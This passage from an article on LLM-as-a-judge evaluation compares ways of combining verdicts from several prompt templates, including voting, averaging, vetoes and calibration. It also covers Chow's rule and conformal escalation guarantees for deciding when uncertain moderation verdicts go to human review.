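|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common rating | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average rating | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rating with more than half the votes, other items dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
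| Rating with more than half the votes, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Taking the most common rating did worse than the original prompt on two of the three datasets. Averaging did better on all three, which supports keeping the whole distribution when the labels form a scale. The fourth row has the highest figures, but it excludes the items on which the prompts disagreed most. Among the methods that score every item, averaging came first on two datasets. Across all the rating-scale tasks in the study, 41% of items had no rating with more than half the votes.

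Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare five prompts with five runs of one prompt, so some of the gain may come from asking more often. Repetition does make a noisy judge's verdicts more stable. In Yagubyan's tests, the majority of 11 calls under one template matched the majority of 50 calls with 95% probability on average.

To avoid making five calls for every item, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the majority, and ran the other prompts only when it predicted a mismatch. They report that this cuts the average from five calls to about two. But their calculation covers only items whose first verdict matched the majority, which were 44% of items on the rating scales. Including the other items raises the average to about three.

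*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for reducing sensitivity to prompt format on 52 tasks, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Averaging the label probabilities over several formats significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst format for four of the eight models. It also lowered accuracy, because one bad format could drag down the average.

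A majority vote is less affected by a single bad format. On ten of the tasks, voting cut the average gap from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model, as expected if the formats share most of their errors.

Batch calibration was the most effective method that needed no training. It subtracts each label's average log probability over a batch of items, which removes a general preference for one label. This raised accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap for six. But it also tends to even out how often each label is assigned. When 90% of the items had the same label, it performed worse than ordinary prompting with two worked examples, so it is risky for moderation, where most comments are harmless.

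Training has not removed the problem either. When Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned the eight models on varied formats, accuracy rose, but the gap narrowed significantly for only one. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* that the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40–57% of performance after training designed to reduce it. Using a single template in each training batch often worked at least as well as the specialised methods.

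### Ties, missing votes and vetoes

An odd number of templates prevents ties only if there are two labels and every template returns one. How evaluators count ties can affect measured accuracy more than voting does. Hossain and colleagues used ten open judges, which tied on 13% of pairs. They counted ties as errors, so the majority vote's accuracy was 60.3%, below the average judge's 63%. Breaking the ties at random would have added about 6.5 points. A tie is a good reason to withhold a verdict that has consequences for someone.

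Missing votes can also distort the result unnoticed. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge whether feedback on students' programs was valid, and required eight "valid" votes to accept it. About 9.7% of the votes were missing, and each missing vote made acceptance less likely. The estimated share of valid feedback was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. After repairs reduced the missing votes to 3.5%, the largest error was 4.8 points. Counting only the votes cast and requiring a minimum number of votes for a verdict is safer, but it doesn't remove the bias if votes are missing mainly on hard items.

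The judges in that study were also too lenient. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore let four "invalid" votes overrule the rest, which reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. They chose the threshold of four using human labels for the same six systems they measured the error on, so the rule may work less well on new systems. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a stricter veto, in which a red label from any one of three judges overrules the others.

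A veto suits judges that mostly err in one direction. It would increase the number of harmless comments flagged if the templates already flag too many.

### When to withhold a verdict

Chow, an engineer who studied automatic character recognition, worked out the basic rule for rejecting uncertain cases. Let $C_w$ be the cost of a wrong verdict, $C_r$ the cost of a review, and $p$ the probability that the verdict is right. Assuming that the review finds the right answer, the system should keep the verdict only if

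$$p\ge 1-\frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

If wrongly removing a comment is as bad as ten extra reviews, a vote to remove it should stand without review only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. With five independent templates, each right 80% of the time, and equally common labels, a three-to-two vote is right 80% of the time and a four-to-one vote 98.5%. The moderator should therefore review only the three-to-two votes.

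With the misleading items, three-to-two verdicts are correct 88.9% of the time, four-to-one verdicts 99.8% and unanimous verdicts 83.3%. Chow's rule would then send the unanimous verdicts to review and keep the four-to-one verdicts. Real judges are unlikely to produce this pattern, and Kohli's unanimous verdicts were more accurate than the split ones. But the example shows that a vote count is not a probability of being correct. To apply Chow's rule, an evaluator has to measure how often each kind of vote is correct against human labels.

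To draw a risk–coverage curve, the evaluator ranks the items by confidence and plots the error rate among the verdicts kept against the share kept. For the independent templates, the error rate is 0.1% at 32.8% coverage, 0.9% at 74.4% and 5.8% at full coverage. The moderator can choose a coverage level that leaves no more withheld items than the available reviewers can handle. With the misleading items, withholding the split votes would do harm, because the error rate rises from 11.0% at full coverage to 16.7% at 59.9% coverage.

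### Escalation with a guarantee

The threshold can also come with a statistical guarantee. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a few hundred items labelled by people. They set a very high confidence threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it. Then they lower the threshold step by step, as long as an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate stays below the target. If the judge disagrees on 20 of 300 items, the observed rate is 6.7% and the 90% upper limit is about 9%, which meets a target of 10%. With 25 disagreements, the limit is nearly 11%, so the threshold is too low.

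For a target risk $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the resulting threshold $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$P\big(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\hat\lambda\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled items. Items below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and the system withholds a verdict if the last judge is also unsure.

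On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of comparisons when it had to judge all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept 63.2% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those judgements. Choosing GPT-4's threshold without the safety margin met the target in 54% of splits. These models are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, although a weak judge keeps fewer verdicts.

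Varying the prompt helped measure a judge's confidence. Jung and colleagues asked the judge five times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10. Examples with random labels reduced it to 0.11, so most of the benefit apparently came from varying the examples rather than from the human labels. Disagreement between prompts can therefore be a good sign that a verdict is unreliable, although agreement is only weak evidence that it is correct.

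A judge's own statement that it is unsure seems to be a poorer warning of error. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) had GPT-5 sort 6,990 software projects into categories and allowed it to answer "Unsure". It gave that answer for 20 projects, and after a second attempt with more evidence only five were left for people to settle. But in a test on 68 projects, it mislabelled three. If that rate held for the full set, about 300 projects would be mislabelled, nearly all without the model expressing doubt.

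Several methods extend the guarantee. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted verdicts on pairs of replies. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies a similar limit to several judges and can pass uncertain pairs to people. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) puts uncertain items through a second kind of evaluation before withholding a verdict, which leaves fewer items undecided. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a system that returns a shortlist of replies and names a single winner only when it can certify the choice.

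All such guarantees are averages over items like those in the labelled sample. A moderator with 95% agreement overall could still have much lower agreement on comments in one dialect, or on a kind of insult that appeared after calibration.

### When people disagree too

Some conflicts between templates reflect real disagreement among people. An average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons where Jung and colleagues' system withheld a verdict, compared with 90.2% on those it judged. A stronger model can't settle such a disagreement, and one human reviewer adds only one more opinion. It may be better to ask several people, or to make the policy more precise.

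A three-to-two split between templates does not mean that two fifths of people would disagree. Even across Kohli's nine models, the spread of verdicts had a correlation of only 0.30 with the spread of human labels, so anyone reporting how divided people are needs to collect human judgements.

### Choosing a rule by purpose

To estimate a rate, such as the share of toxic comments, a researcher should keep every item, average the labels over the templates and correct the result using a random sample labelled by humans. Withholding disputed verdicts would bias the estimate, because disputed comments are rarely typical. Voting can bias it too. If each template independently flags a borderline comment with a probability of 30%, one template flags an average of 30 in 100 such comments and a majority of five flags about 16, but either figure may differ from the true number.

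An evaluator who ranks models should judge them all with the same templates and check whether the order holds under each one. In a test by Subasic and colleagues, four models changed places in 43% of the comparisons between prompts on factual questions, but never on one set of dialogues. Each ranking used only 100 items, so close models could easily swap. If the order depends on the template, the evaluator should report a tie.

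A significance test should count each item once, however many judges vote on it. When Hossain and colleagues treated the ten judges' votes as independent, the difference between two sets of replies was significant in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each item counted once. The two sets did differ, but treating votes as independent would also exaggerate the evidence for a difference that didn't exist.

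To act on a single case, the moderator needs Chow's threshold and the accuracy of each kind of vote, measured against human labels. A person should review split votes on serious decisions, along with a random sample of unanimous ones, because errors that all the templates share don't split the vote. If unanimous verdicts in the sample are wrong too often for the decision at stake, a person has to review every case before anyone acts on it.
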